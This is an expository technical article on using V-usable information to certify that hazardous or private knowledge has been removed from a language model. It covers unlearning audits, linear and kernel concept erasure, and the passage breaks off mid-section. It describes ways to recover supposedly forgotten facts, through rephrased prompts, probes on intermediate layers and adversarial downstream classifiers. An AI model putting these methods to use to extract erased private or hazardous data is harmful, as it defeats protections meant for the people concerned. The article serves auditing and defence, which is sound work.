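# V-usable information as a test of whether knowledge is absent from a model

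## What V-information measures and what a certificate of absence would say

Predictive V-information measures how much a predictor of limited ability can learn about one quantity from another. V is the set of prediction methods the predictor may use. The measure extends information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Shannon's measures assume a predictor with unlimited computing power, whereas V-information depends on who is predicting. An encrypted message, for example, holds plenty of V-information for a reader with the key but almost none for a reader without it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure as a general tool for machine learning.

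V-information could be used to audit AI models. Suppose a developer announces that a language model no longer contains some hazardous or private knowledge, such as a method for culturing a pathogen or a named person's medical history, and an auditor wants a number to support that claim. A V-information value near zero would mean that the chosen predictors get almost nothing about the removed facts from the model's internal states, but it is much less clear that such a value shows the knowledge is absent.

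Developers call this kind of removal unlearning. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) explains that the exact method is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data, which is infeasible for a large language model. Developers therefore use approximate methods, which adjust the finished model's parameters to remove the influence of a forget set, the documents or questions whose content the model should lose. These methods come without a formal guarantee. If the company that runs the model has received a deletion request under data protection law, it needs some way to check the result.

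Asking a model questions is the obvious way to check whether knowledge is absent, but it is a weak test. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study of models that seemed, on standard tests, to have forgotten specific information, but revealed some of it when researchers altered the questions and used strategic prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

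An auditor with access to the model can look inside it instead. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. The auditor trains a probe, a small predictor that takes the activations as input and outputs a probability for each possible answer, while the model stays fixed. If the probe does better than guessing on questions it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the answers. If the probe fails, the auditor has learned something about this probe and these activations, but it is hard to say exactly what.

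### From entropy to V-information

Suppose every question in an audit has four equally likely answers. The answer is the target variable, Y, and the activations are X. Entropy measures uncertainty about Y in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and four equally likely answers are as uncertain as two tosses, so the entropy here is 2 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which entropy falls when an ideal predictor, with unlimited computing power, is given X.

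An auditor cannot use mutual information to distinguish a model that knows the answers from one that has only read the questions. Because each question has one right answer, an ideal predictor can map every question to its answer if the activations preserve enough of the wording to tell the questions apart. Mutual information then reaches the full 2 bits, even for a model that never encountered the facts. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case in which every sentence is numbered with its own integer. That integer has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as the activations of the language model BERT, though nobody would say that it represents grammar or sentiment.

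Xu and colleagues replace the ideal predictor with a limited one. Their starting point is a predictive family V, a set of functions f that the predictor may choose from. Each function accepts either an input x or a blank, written ∅, and returns a probability distribution over the possible values of Y. The notation f[x](y) means the probability that f gives to the value y after seeing x. Two quantities follow:

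H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

The expression inside the brackets is the log loss, a penalty that is zero when the predictor gives the true answer a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. E is the average over the distribution of inputs and answers, and "inf" is the lowest value that members of V can reach or approach. So H_V(Y), the V-entropy, is the best average loss without sight of the input, and H_V(Y|X), the conditional V-entropy, is the best with it. V-information is the difference:

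I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

In the four-answer audit, the best blind predictor gives each answer a probability of 0.25, so its loss is −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits per question. Suppose the best probe in the family has an average loss of 1.7 bits. The V-information is then 2 − 1.7 = 0.3 bits. A loss of 1.7 bits on every question would mean giving the right answer a probability of about 0.31 instead of 0.25, a slight edge for the extractor (whoever or whatever is trying to recover the answer).

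*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates the two entropies by training two predictors, one with the input and one with an empty input, and comparing their losses on fresh examples. For an ordinary probe, the second predictor can learn only the base rate, the frequency of each answer.

To count as a predictive family, a set of functions V must meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If some member of V can output a distribution P, V must also contain a member that outputs P for every input and for the blank. Many machine learning models satisfy this, because setting some weights to zero makes them ignore the input. A linear probe does too if it includes a constant term. Without one, it can ignore the activations only by assigning every answer the same probability, whatever the base rates are.

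Xu and colleagues show that if a family lacks optional ignorance, V-information can be negative, or it can be positive even when the activations are unrelated to the answer. Suppose there are four equally likely answers, and a predictor that sees the activations must put 90% on one answer and split the other 10% evenly among the rest. A predictor that doesn't see them can give each answer 25%, for an expected loss of 2 bits. If the activations have nothing to do with the answer, the predictor that sees them has an expected loss of about 3.7 bits, so V-information is about −1.7 bits. If instead only the predictor that doesn't see the activations must put 90% on one answer, the same useless activations appear to supply 1.7 bits.

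Under this condition, V-information is never negative, and it is zero whenever X and Y are statistically independent. But a value of zero does not imply independence, which weakens the case for treating it as a certificate of absence. Suppose the activations contain two independent fair bits, and the target is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. An unrestricted predictor recovers the target perfectly, so mutual information is 1 bit. A log-linear predictor applies a linear map and then a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. It can only add up the separate effects of the two bits, and neither bit on its own shifts the odds, so its V-information is exactly zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes the general point that neural network activations that encode a target in a highly nonlinear form can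 contain a lot of information about it, but little that is linearly usable.

V-information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is the same from X to Y as from Y to X. Some functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, hard to invert, and modern cryptography relies on them. If V contains every method that runs in a practical amount of time, the input to such a function provides a lot of V-information about the output, but the output provides very little about the input. For an audit, the relevant direction is from activations to answers.

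V-information reduces to familiar quantities for some choices of the family V. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. A more restricted family gives a scaled version of R². Suppose Y is a number and the family predicts it with bell curves of fixed variance one half, centred on a linear function of X. The log loss, in natural-logarithm units, is then the squared error plus a constant. The best prediction without X is the mean of Y, whose average squared error is the variance of Y, and the best prediction with X is the ordinary regression line. The difference between the two losses is the variance that the regression explains, which is R² multiplied by the variance of Y. (When Y has several components, the multiplier is the sum of their variances.)

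### The encrypted message

In Shannon's theory, computation on a signal cannot add to the information it carries about something else. This rule is called the data processing inequality, and it is written I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t of X.

The corresponding rule does not hold for V-information, and Xu and colleagues explain why with an encrypted message. Suppose someone encrypts a text with RSA, a standard public-key cipher, and the public key is known. A reader with unlimited computing power can compute the plain text from the encrypted text and the reverse, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic. Now let V be a set of ordinary language-processing methods, which can identify the topic from the plain text but can do almost nothing with the encrypted text. If X is the encrypted text, Y is the topic and t is decryption, then decryption creates usable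 information, because I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0.

Ethayarajh and colleagues write that this result violates the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, denies any violation on the grounds that processing only makes existing information more usable. They disagree mostly about wording. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information and remains true, but it does not hold when V-information replaces mutual information.

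This is a welcome feature for machine learning because it explains why training a network to extract features from raw data is useful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a related theory for observers with bounded computing power. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that reached superhuman strength from the rules alone, though on Shannon's account it learned next to nothing. The paper also stresses the reverse case, in which the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks like pure noise to any observer who lacks the secret seed and has only a practical amount of computing time.

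The same feature can mislead an auditor. If unlearning scrambled a set of facts instead of deleting them, V-information would be near zero for a family that can't unscramble them, even though someone with the right method could still extract the facts. The choice of layer also matters. Each layer of a language model computes its activations from those of the previous layer, so mutual information about the answer can't increase from one layer to the next. V-information can increase, so a low value at layer 10 doesn't rule out a high value at layer 20.

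### The form of a certificate

Xu and colleagues used V-information to recover the structure of dependence among variables, infer which genes regulate which, and put shuffled video frames in order. They did not propose it as a test for absence. Ethayarajh and colleagues later used it to measure how difficult a dataset is for a given model, and Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, used it to measure how much more informative product listings on Etsy have become to AI agents.

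The original paper comes closest to an audit in its experiment on fairness, which already showed the risk of relying on a low value. Fairness researchers try to build representations of people from which a predictor cannot recover a sensitive attribute such as gender or age. Xu and colleagues point out that existing methods train the representation against an adversary, and so in effect minimise V-information for the adversary's own family. They then attacked such representations with other families, on three standard datasets. Each type of attacker usually extracted least from the features that had been trained against it. In one case, a small neural network recovered the sensitive attribute from features trained against a method that averages over nearby examples, with a score of 0.857 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

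Goel and colleagues come closer to the idea of a certificate. They measure the information about deleted data that a model shares with its earlier self, and suggest that as this quantity approaches zero it could serve as a certificate of unlearning. Stated in terms of V-information, a certificate of absence would take this form:

> With confidence 1 − δ, predictors in family V can extract at most ε bits about target Y from the model's activations at layer ℓ when inputs come from distribution D.

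A certificate of absence has to specify five things: the target, the input distribution, the layer or other access point, the family of predictors, and the threshold with its confidence. A hypothetical example is that, with 95% confidence, log-linear probes on layer 20 activations can extract at most 0.05 bits about the correct answer to four-choice virology questions from a specified pool. Changing any of the five makes it a different claim, which needs its own evidence.

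The choice of target determines what is supposed to be missing from the model. Goel and colleagues train probes to predict whether a given text belonged to the deleted data, not what the text says, and low V-information about one does not imply low V-information about the other. A certificate of absence differs from certified unlearning in the same way. Certified unlearning is an established guarantee that the model after unlearning is statistically close to one made without the deleted data, so it concerns the influence of particular documents. This guarantee could satisfy a copyright holder but would not satisfy a biosecurity auditor, because a model trained without a document may still know its contents from another source.

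V-information is an average over a distribution of inputs, so a certificate of absence must specify which distribution it covers. A certificate for textbook phrasing does not extend to oblique or adversarial phrasing. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that even a single example's value depends on the collection it comes from. "That was great!" would score differently among restaurant reviews than among film reviews. In the Microsoft experiment that Hughes describes, changing the questions was part of what exposed the supposedly forgotten information.

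*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the access point matters. A model was asked in what year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning, it answered 2004, but a probe on layer 28, a few layers below the output, still produced the correct answer, 2005. The paper attributes this to the last step of the computation, where a decoder converts the final activations into a score for each word and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the secret lies along a direction in the activations that changes every score equally, the output reveals nothing about it, even though the activations keep all of it. Under some assumptions about noise, Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the information at the output can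 be zero while the information in the activations is arbitrarily large.

Measured V-information also differs between a model's layers. Hewitt and colleagues used log-linear probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict the grammatical relation that governs each word. Compared with the plain word representations, the first layer that uses context gave 0.99 more bits and the second gave 0.81 more.

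The family is the hardest part to specify, because it represents everyone who might try to extract the knowledge. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's privacy authorities, takes a similar approach to deciding whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires the likelihood of obtaining someone's data from the model to be insignificant, taking into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. This standard also depends on the extractor, but it describes the extractor by cost, time and available technology, whereas V-information requires a precise set of functions. The EDPB's wording can cover new techniques as they appear, but the family is fixed at the time of the audit, so a richer family may reveal knowledge that the audit missed.

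A threshold of zero may be too strict for certifying absence, because the wording of a question often hints at its answer, so a probe may score above zero even on a reference model, one trained without the forget set. A small positive threshold can hide large leaks on a few questions. The 0.3 bits in the four-answer audit could mean that the model leaks a little on every question, or that it leaks the full 2 bits on 15% of the questions and nothing on the others, since 0.15 × 2 is also 0.3. The second pattern is far worse for private data because it fully exposes some people. Ethayarajh and colleagues address this problem with pointwise V-information, which compares the sighted and blind predictors' losses on each example and averages to the ordinary V-information. An auditor could report the highest pointwise value alongside the average.

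The confidence level accounts for the auditor seeing only a finite sample, and Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that is tighter for simpler families and larger samples. But the certificate also needs an upper bound on the V-information, and a trained probe gives only a lower one. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes a test for certified unlearning with the same limitation. The test gives a lower bound, at a chosen confidence, on how far an algorithm falls short of the ideal, so a high result is direct evidence of a weak guarantee, but a low result leaves open how weak it is. Similarly, a probe's loss can't be lower than that of the best predictor in its family, so, sampling error aside, the V-information it reports is at most the true value. This matters little for log-linear probes, because their training problem has no false optima. For large neural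 families, Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge, there is no guarantee that training has found the best predictor. If such a probe reports 0.05 bits, the auditor knows that at least about that much can be extracted, but not how much more.

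## Linear concept erasure, where V-information can be made exactly zero

Concept erasure means editing a model's internal representations so that predictors can no longer recover a particular property from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Researchers use it to keep classifiers from relying on a protected attribute, and to measure how much a model depends on a property by removing it. It is an unusually good case for certifying absence, because a theorem guarantees that a simple edit can make V-information exactly zero for log-linear predictors.

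Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, brought V-information into this field. Let X be the representation, Z the protected attribute and h the edit, so that h(X) is the representation after erasure. In their definition, h ε-guards X against Z over a family V if

I_V(h(X)→Z) < ε

Guardedness is the previous section's certificate of absence without the confidence level. The paper's main case is log-linear guardedness, where V contains the log-linear predictors. When ε is close to zero, none of these predictors does noticeably better than the base rate.

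### Equal means and the base rate

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat the base rate under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean representation. This theorem makes a trained probe unnecessary. A class is the set of inputs that share one value of the attribute, such as all biographies of women. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. Log loss is convex in the scores that a log-linear predictor computes before its softmax, so the theorem covers log-linear V-information.

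The proof that equal means are enough uses Jensen's inequality, which is the convexity property applied to a whole distribution. Take any linear predictor, which gives a representation x the scores b + Wx, and consider one class at a time. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over the class is at least the loss of the average score. Because the predictor is linear, its average score over the class equals the score it gives to the class's mean representation. If all classes have the same mean μ, that score is b + Wμ for every class:

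E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + W·E[X|Z], Z)] = E[L(b + Wμ, Z)]

The last expression is the loss of a predictor that outputs b + Wμ for every input. So no linear predictor does better than the best constant predictor, which under log loss outputs the base rates.

Conversely, any difference between class means gives log-linear predictors some V-information. Suppose a predictor ignores the input (W = 0) and gives each class i its base rate pᵢ. The slope of its expected log loss with respect to the weights for class i is pᵢ(μ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the mean of that class and μ is the overall mean. If μᵢ differs from μ, the slope is not zero, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss below the base-rate level.

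An auditor can therefore check a dataset for log-linear guardedness by comparing averages. Equal averages prove that the V-information is zero, whereas a trained probe gives only a lower bound. This proof holds for the dataset used to compute the averages, and some estimation error remains on new data.

### The closed-form eraser

The class means of X are equal exactly when every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every class label. An edit r(x) = Px + b therefore guards Z exactly when the matrix P maps to zero every direction in which X covaries with Z. If Z has two values, the only such direction is the difference between the two class means.

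Setting the whole representation to zero would meet this condition, but it would also destroy everything else. Belrose and colleagues look for the edit with the smallest mean squared change, and they find a formula for it that needs no training:

r(x) = x − Σ^½ Π Σ^−½ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of X, and Π is a projection. Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the mean. Multiplying by Σ^−½ then whitens the data, rescaling them so that the variance is the same in every direction. Π keeps only the part along the directions that covary with Z after whitening, and Σ^½ reverses the whitening. The result is the linearly available information about Z, which the formula subtracts from x. This method is called LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure.

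A small example from Belrose and colleagues shows why LEACE uses whitening. Suppose the first coordinate and the label are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the second coordinate is their sum. Replacing the second coordinate with zero erases the label, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate. The copy also contains no information about the label, but it is closer on average to the old value, so the mean squared change is only 1.

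*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that any two projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions once someone refits a linear classifier without regularisation. The choice between such edits therefore makes no difference to an extractor who retrains in this way. It does matter when the rest of the model stays frozen, because the frozen layers then receive inputs they were not trained on. The paper's eraser, SPLICE, removes the same directions as LEACE while preserving the covariance between the representation and a chosen task.

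LEACE removed a single direction from BERT's representations of short biographies, after which logistic regression predicted gender only at chance. Erasing a property from a whole language model is harder because a later layer can make it linearly readable again. Belrose and colleagues therefore use a method they call concept scrubbing, which edits every layer in order and fits each eraser to the activations that the already edited layers produce.

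They used it to remove part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from several language models. The prediction loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing random directions left it at 0.69. The loss of Pythia 12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that a predictor gets from token frequencies alone. So developers can bring log-linear V-information to zero at every layer, but doing so may ruin the model if it relies on the property.

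### When bits and accuracy part

An extractor can do better than random guessing even when log-linear V-information is zero. Suppose two classes are equally common and the representation is a single number. In class A the number is +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. In class B it is −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1. Both means are zero, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so log-linear V-information is exactly zero. But an extractor that guesses A for positive numbers and B for negative ones is right 90% of the time.

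This happens because log loss depends on how confident the wrong predictions are. A log-linear predictor with a slope of 1 gives the right class a probability of 73% when the number is +1 or −1, but only about 0.0001 when it is +9 or −9, a loss of 13 bits. Its average loss is about 1.7 bits, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that always gives 50%. Every nonzero slope has an average loss above 1 bit, so training on log loss produces a slope of zero. The trained probe's accuracy is then also 50%, even though any positive slope would give 90%.

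Ravfogel and colleagues make a similar point with a classifier that always gives the correct one of two labels a probability slightly above one half. It never errs, but its loss is close to 1 bit. This shows that a single classifier can have perfect accuracy and high loss, but not that the same holds for a whole family. In the full log-linear family, multiplying that classifier's weights by a large number would bring its loss close to zero, so V-information would be almost 1 bit. Their example is therefore a problem mainly for families that limit confidence, such as heavily regularised probes, while the example of the mirror-image classes doesn't depend on such a limit.

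Ravfogel and colleagues respond with a second definition of guardedness, based on accuracy. Let A_V(Z) be the best accuracy that any member of V achieves without seeing the representation, and A_V(Z|X) the best accuracy with it. The quantity to keep below ε is then

I^A_V(X→Z) = A_V(Z|X) − A_V(Z)

For two balanced classes, this lies between 0 and 0.5. In the mirror-image example it is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the accuracy-based definition detects a leak that does not show up when V-information is measured in bits.

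The accuracy-based definition also yields a fairness guarantee. Suppose the two groups are equally common overall, and someone trains a two-way linear classifier on guarded representations for another task. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the differences between the groups in how often the classifier gives each output add up to at most 4ε. If the sum were larger, an extractor could predict the group from the classifier's output with accuracy above ½ + ε, which the definition rules out. With ε = 0.05, the rate of either output can differ between the groups by at most 10 percentage points.

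Accuracy can miss leaks too, especially for rare attributes. Suppose 10% of patients have some condition, and the representation distinguishes a fifth of patients, 40% of whom have it, from the rest, 2.5% of whom do. The best guess for every patient is still "no", so accuracy does not improve. But the representation provides about 0.14 bits of information about the condition, which would be useful to an insurer. A certificate for a rare and sensitive attribute therefore needs a bound on information in bits as well as a bound on accuracy.

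### Leakage through a downstream classifier

People often see only the output of a classifier trained on erased representations. For example, a recruitment firm might erase gender from its representations of CVs, train a classifier on them to predict profession, and pass on only the predicted professions. Those predictions can have more V-information about gender than the representations do, just as decryption created usable information in the earlier example.

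For binary classifiers, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the leak stays below ε, but only for a simplified family of discretized log-linear predictors. These predictors can output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, depending on which side of a linear boundary the input falls. The downstream classifier is itself a linear boundary. A second predictor that receives only the classifier's output can keep the two labels, swap them or ignore them, and each option is itself a discretized log-linear predictor on the original representation. The second predictor therefore can't extract more information from the classifier's output than the family could already extract from the representation.

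The simplification matters because LEACE guards against ordinary log-linear predictors, so an auditor can't apply the two-output guarantee to its results without a further check. In the mirror-image example, an ordinary log-linear predictor gains zero bits from the representation. But a downstream classifier that outputs the sign of the number produces a label that matches the class 90% of the time, and such a predictor gains 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits from this label. The theorem still holds because the discretized family contains the threshold rule, so these data do not count as guarded under that family.

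The guarantee fails with more than two outputs. One example has four equally likely points at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), each labeled by the sign of the product of its coordinates. This is a geometric version of the earlier example with two independent bits. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so log-linear V-information is zero.

Suppose a softmax classifier has four outputs, one per quadrant, with weights α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). At the point (1, 1) its scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, it gives the correct quadrant a probability of 99.5%, and by symmetry the same is true at the other three points. A second log-linear predictor can recover the label from the name of the quadrant alone, and so obtains the full bit. Choosing the largest of four scores is a nonlinear operation, even though the boundary between any two outputs is a straight line.

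Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this by showing that if a set of linear boundaries divides the space into regions that each contain only one value of the attribute, a softmax classifier with one output per region can leak almost the whole bit. Earlier work on erasure had assumed the opposite, on the grounds that a linear output layer can't recover what no linear predictor can find. Belrose and colleagues correctly note that this attack falls outside their theorem, because one classifier stacked on another is no longer linear. But this limits the theorem's value as a certificate. A language model's own output layer is a softmax over thousands of tokens, so someone who only reads the model's chosen words may already be using a predictor outside the linear family.

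Ravfogel and colleagues tested the leak on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short online biographies labeled with gender and profession. They represented each biography with BERT and erased gender with RLACE, an earlier method that trains a projection against a log-linear adversary. After erasure, the accuracy of log-linear models in predicting gender was at most 2 percentage points above the majority rate. The researchers then trained two kinds of downstream classifier on the erased representations.

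The first kind of classifier chose between the two professions in each of 15 pairs, such as physician and nurse. Its predictions leaked little information about gender. When the researchers instead trained a two-output classifier specifically to pass on information about gender, it leaked more, though still less than the original representations contained. They attribute the remaining leak to RLACE's imperfect performance on new data.

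The second kind had between 2 and 64 softmax outputs, and the researchers trained it together with a second classifier that predicted gender from those outputs. With 4 to 8 outputs, the pair recovered gender almost completely. The outputs were whatever labels best helped predict gender, rather than professions, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary profession classifier would leak as much. The adversarial result is still the relevant one for certifying absence, because someone trying to extract gender can choose the labels. The whole attack is a neural network with one hidden layer of 4 to 8 units, which is only slightly beyond the log-linear family.

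### Leakage within task classes

A linear extractor can also recover gender after erasure if it is given other information about the person, such as their profession. Suppose a dataset has equally many men and women, 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and for the men the shares are reversed. After erasure, the representation is a single number: 10 for male nurses, 4 for female nurses, 0 for male surgeons and −6 for female surgeons. The mean for women is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2, and the mean for men is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Log-linear V-information about gender is therefore zero. But a linear extractor that is also given the profession can separate men from women perfectly, because the number is 6 higher for men in both professions.

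There is 1 bit of uncertainty about gender, and knowing the profession alone removes 0.28 bits of it. A log-linear predictor that receives both the profession and the number removes the whole bit. So the number gives no usable information to an extractor that has only the number, but 0.72 bits to one that also knows the profession.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this is unavoidable whenever the task and the attribute are associated and the representation remains linearly useful for the task. The covariance between the representation and the attribute is the sum of two parts:

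Cov(X, Z) = average covariance within task classes + covariance between task-class means

Global erasure makes the overall covariance between gender and the representation zero. This covariance is the sum of a within-profession part and a between-profession part. If nurses and surgeons still have different mean representations, and women are more common among nurses, the between-profession part is not zero. The within-profession part must then cancel it, so gender has to covary with the representation within at least one profession. An attribute can leak within a class even if it is unrelated to the task, because LEACE removes only one direction for a two-valued attribute and differences within a class may lie along others.

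Belrose and colleagues' own fairness results fit this pattern. They measured the gap between how often a classifier recognised men's and women's true professions, as a root mean square over all professions. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. The gap compares men and women within the same profession, where their representations can differ by any amount even when the means over the whole dataset are equal.

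Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measured the leak directly by applying LEACE to the surgeon and nurse biographies in Bias in Bios and training a separate linear probe for gender within each profession. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, these probes scored 95.09 after erasure, barely below the 98.62 before erasure. A single linear probe for both professions scored less than 10 after erasure. On tweets, with dialect as the attribute, the score within task classes fell further, from 61.78 to 38.13.

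The experiment by He and colleagues is closer to a real audit. Hospitals increasingly share numerical representations of medical images instead of the images themselves. The researchers used 19,237 chest X-rays. The permitted task was detecting a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one. The researchers measured leakage as the probability that an attacker's score ranks a random image with a tube above a random image without one, so 0.5 is chance.

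After LEACE, the representations passed two standard audits but still leaked information beyond the diagnosis. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, as the theorem requires. An attacker with only the representations scored 0.804 on new patients, which passed as no leak beyond the diagnosis because anyone can get 0.886 from the diagnosis alone. The leak appeared among patients with the same diagnosis, where an attacker who knew that diagnosis still scored 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure.

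Much of that 0.771 comes from a small neural network, which LEACE is not designed to stop. A logistic regression attacker scored 0.606, partly because of estimation error. When the researchers fitted the eraser to the same representations that the hospital would release, logistic regression scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. Some linear leakage therefore remains in this case, but much less than in the biographies. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the researchers tested 85 pairs of attributes with four image models. After LEACE, average scores within task classes were between 0.860 and 0.900, again mostly because of neural network attackers. For one of the models, CLIP, logistic regression averaged 0.579 across all pairs and 0.619 for the most strongly associated third.

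He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the means within each task class instead of over the whole population. When they fitted the eraser to the released representations, logistic regression fell to 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses. TC-LEACE also did less damage to the permitted task: a linear detector of collapsed lungs scored 0.907 on the original representations, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. However, the representations again reveal the tube through its association with the diagnosis, so the global V-information is no longer zero. An auditor can require zero linear information over the whole population or within each task class, but not both if the representations must stay linearly useful for an associated task. The guarantee within each class is the relevant one for the hospital, because the recipients are supposed to learn the diagnosis.

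## What happens when the family is enlarged: kernels and nonlinear predictors

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) uses kernels to guard against a richer family. A kernel κ(x, x′) is a similarity score between two representations that equals the dot product of two longer lists of features, Φ(x)·Φ(x′). A method that needs only dot products can therefore work in the feature space without computing the features. A predictor that is linear in those features can be nonlinear in the original representation.

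Ravfogel and colleagues extended RLACE, whose training is a game between two players. A predictor adjusts its weights to lower its loss on the concept, while the projection removes the direction whose removal raises that loss most. They proved that both players' moves can be computed from only the kernel values between training examples, so the same game works in the feature space. An exact calculation would take time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so they approximated the features with 1,024 numbers per example.

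The game produces an erased point in the feature space, but users need an ordinary representation, and one with exactly those features may not exist. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to output the representation whose features are closest to the erased point. Because of these approximations, the method gives no exact guarantee even against the kernel it was trained on.

They tested the method on GloVe vectors, an older kind of representation for single words, with each word labeled as male-biased or female-biased. The kernels were:

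- linear, x·x′
- polynomial, (γx·x′ + α)^d
- Gaussian, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which falls with distance
- Laplace, which is similar but adds up the absolute differences between coordinates
- sigmoid, tanh(γx·x′ + α)
- two mixtures of the others

Before erasure, attackers using each of these kernels predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. The table shows their average accuracy after erasure. Chance is about 50%. The polynomial attacker in the third column always had different settings from the eraser.

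| Kernel used for erasure | Attacker with same kernel and settings | Polynomial attacker | Linear attacker | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 55% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 61% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 54% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 65% | 97% |

The erasure gave partial protection against the same kernel and almost none against most others. A neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender 97% of the time, whichever kernel the eraser had used. If the two classes are equally common, a predictor that assigns 97% probability to each guess and is right 97% of the time has a log loss of 0.19 bits, so at least 0.81 of the original 1 bit was still usable. Yet a sigmoid attacker scored 49% after every erasure, so an auditor who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that every erasure had worked.

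The erasure did little damage to the representations. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgments of word similarity was 0.400 before erasure and at least 0.387 afterwards. On BERT representations of biographies, erasure with a Gaussian kernel lowered accuracy in predicting profession from 76.9% to 74.2%. The limited damage is not very impressive, because the method removes only one direction in the feature space and most of the information about gender evidently survived.

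### Why kernel families are often not nested

If one family contains another, a guarantee against the larger also covers the smaller (with one exception, explained below). But kernel families often don't contain one another. For representations with two coordinates, the kernel (x·x′)² has the features x₁², x₂² and √2·x₁x₂. No weighted sum of these equals x₁, so the quadratic family does not contain the linear one.

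Ravfogel and colleagues cite the linear and quadratic kernels to explain why protection failed to transfer, but their example works only if the constant α is zero. A positive α, which they used in their experiments, adds a constant and the linear terms x₁ and x₂ to the quadratic kernel's features, so every linear predictor becomes a special case of a quadratic one. The linear attacker scored only 55% after polynomial erasure, which is consistent with this.

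Limits on the size of the weights are another reason. Two polynomial kernels of the same degree with positive α have the same features on different scales. With unlimited weights they would define the same family. But training usually penalises large weights, and a feature on a small scale needs a large weight to have much effect. If squared terms need small weights and linear terms need large ones under one kernel, and the reverse is true under the other, each family contains predictors that the other lacks.

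Gaussian-kernel predictors with unlimited weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so their V-information would essentially equal the mutual information. Limiting the weights makes the family much smaller and dependent on γ. A certificate would therefore have to state the kernel's settings and the limit on the weights, as well as naming the Gaussian kernel.

A richer family can also do worse in practice. The uniform mixture combines the features of all the other kernels, but as an attacker it scored between 49% and 64% where the polynomial kernel alone scored 98%. Since the mixture had the polynomial features available, it presumably failed because of scaling or training.

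### A larger family can have less V-information

Suppose the larger family U contains every predictor in V. Xu and colleagues show that neither entropy can rise when V is replaced by U:

H_U(Y) ≤ H_V(Y) and H_U(Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y|X)

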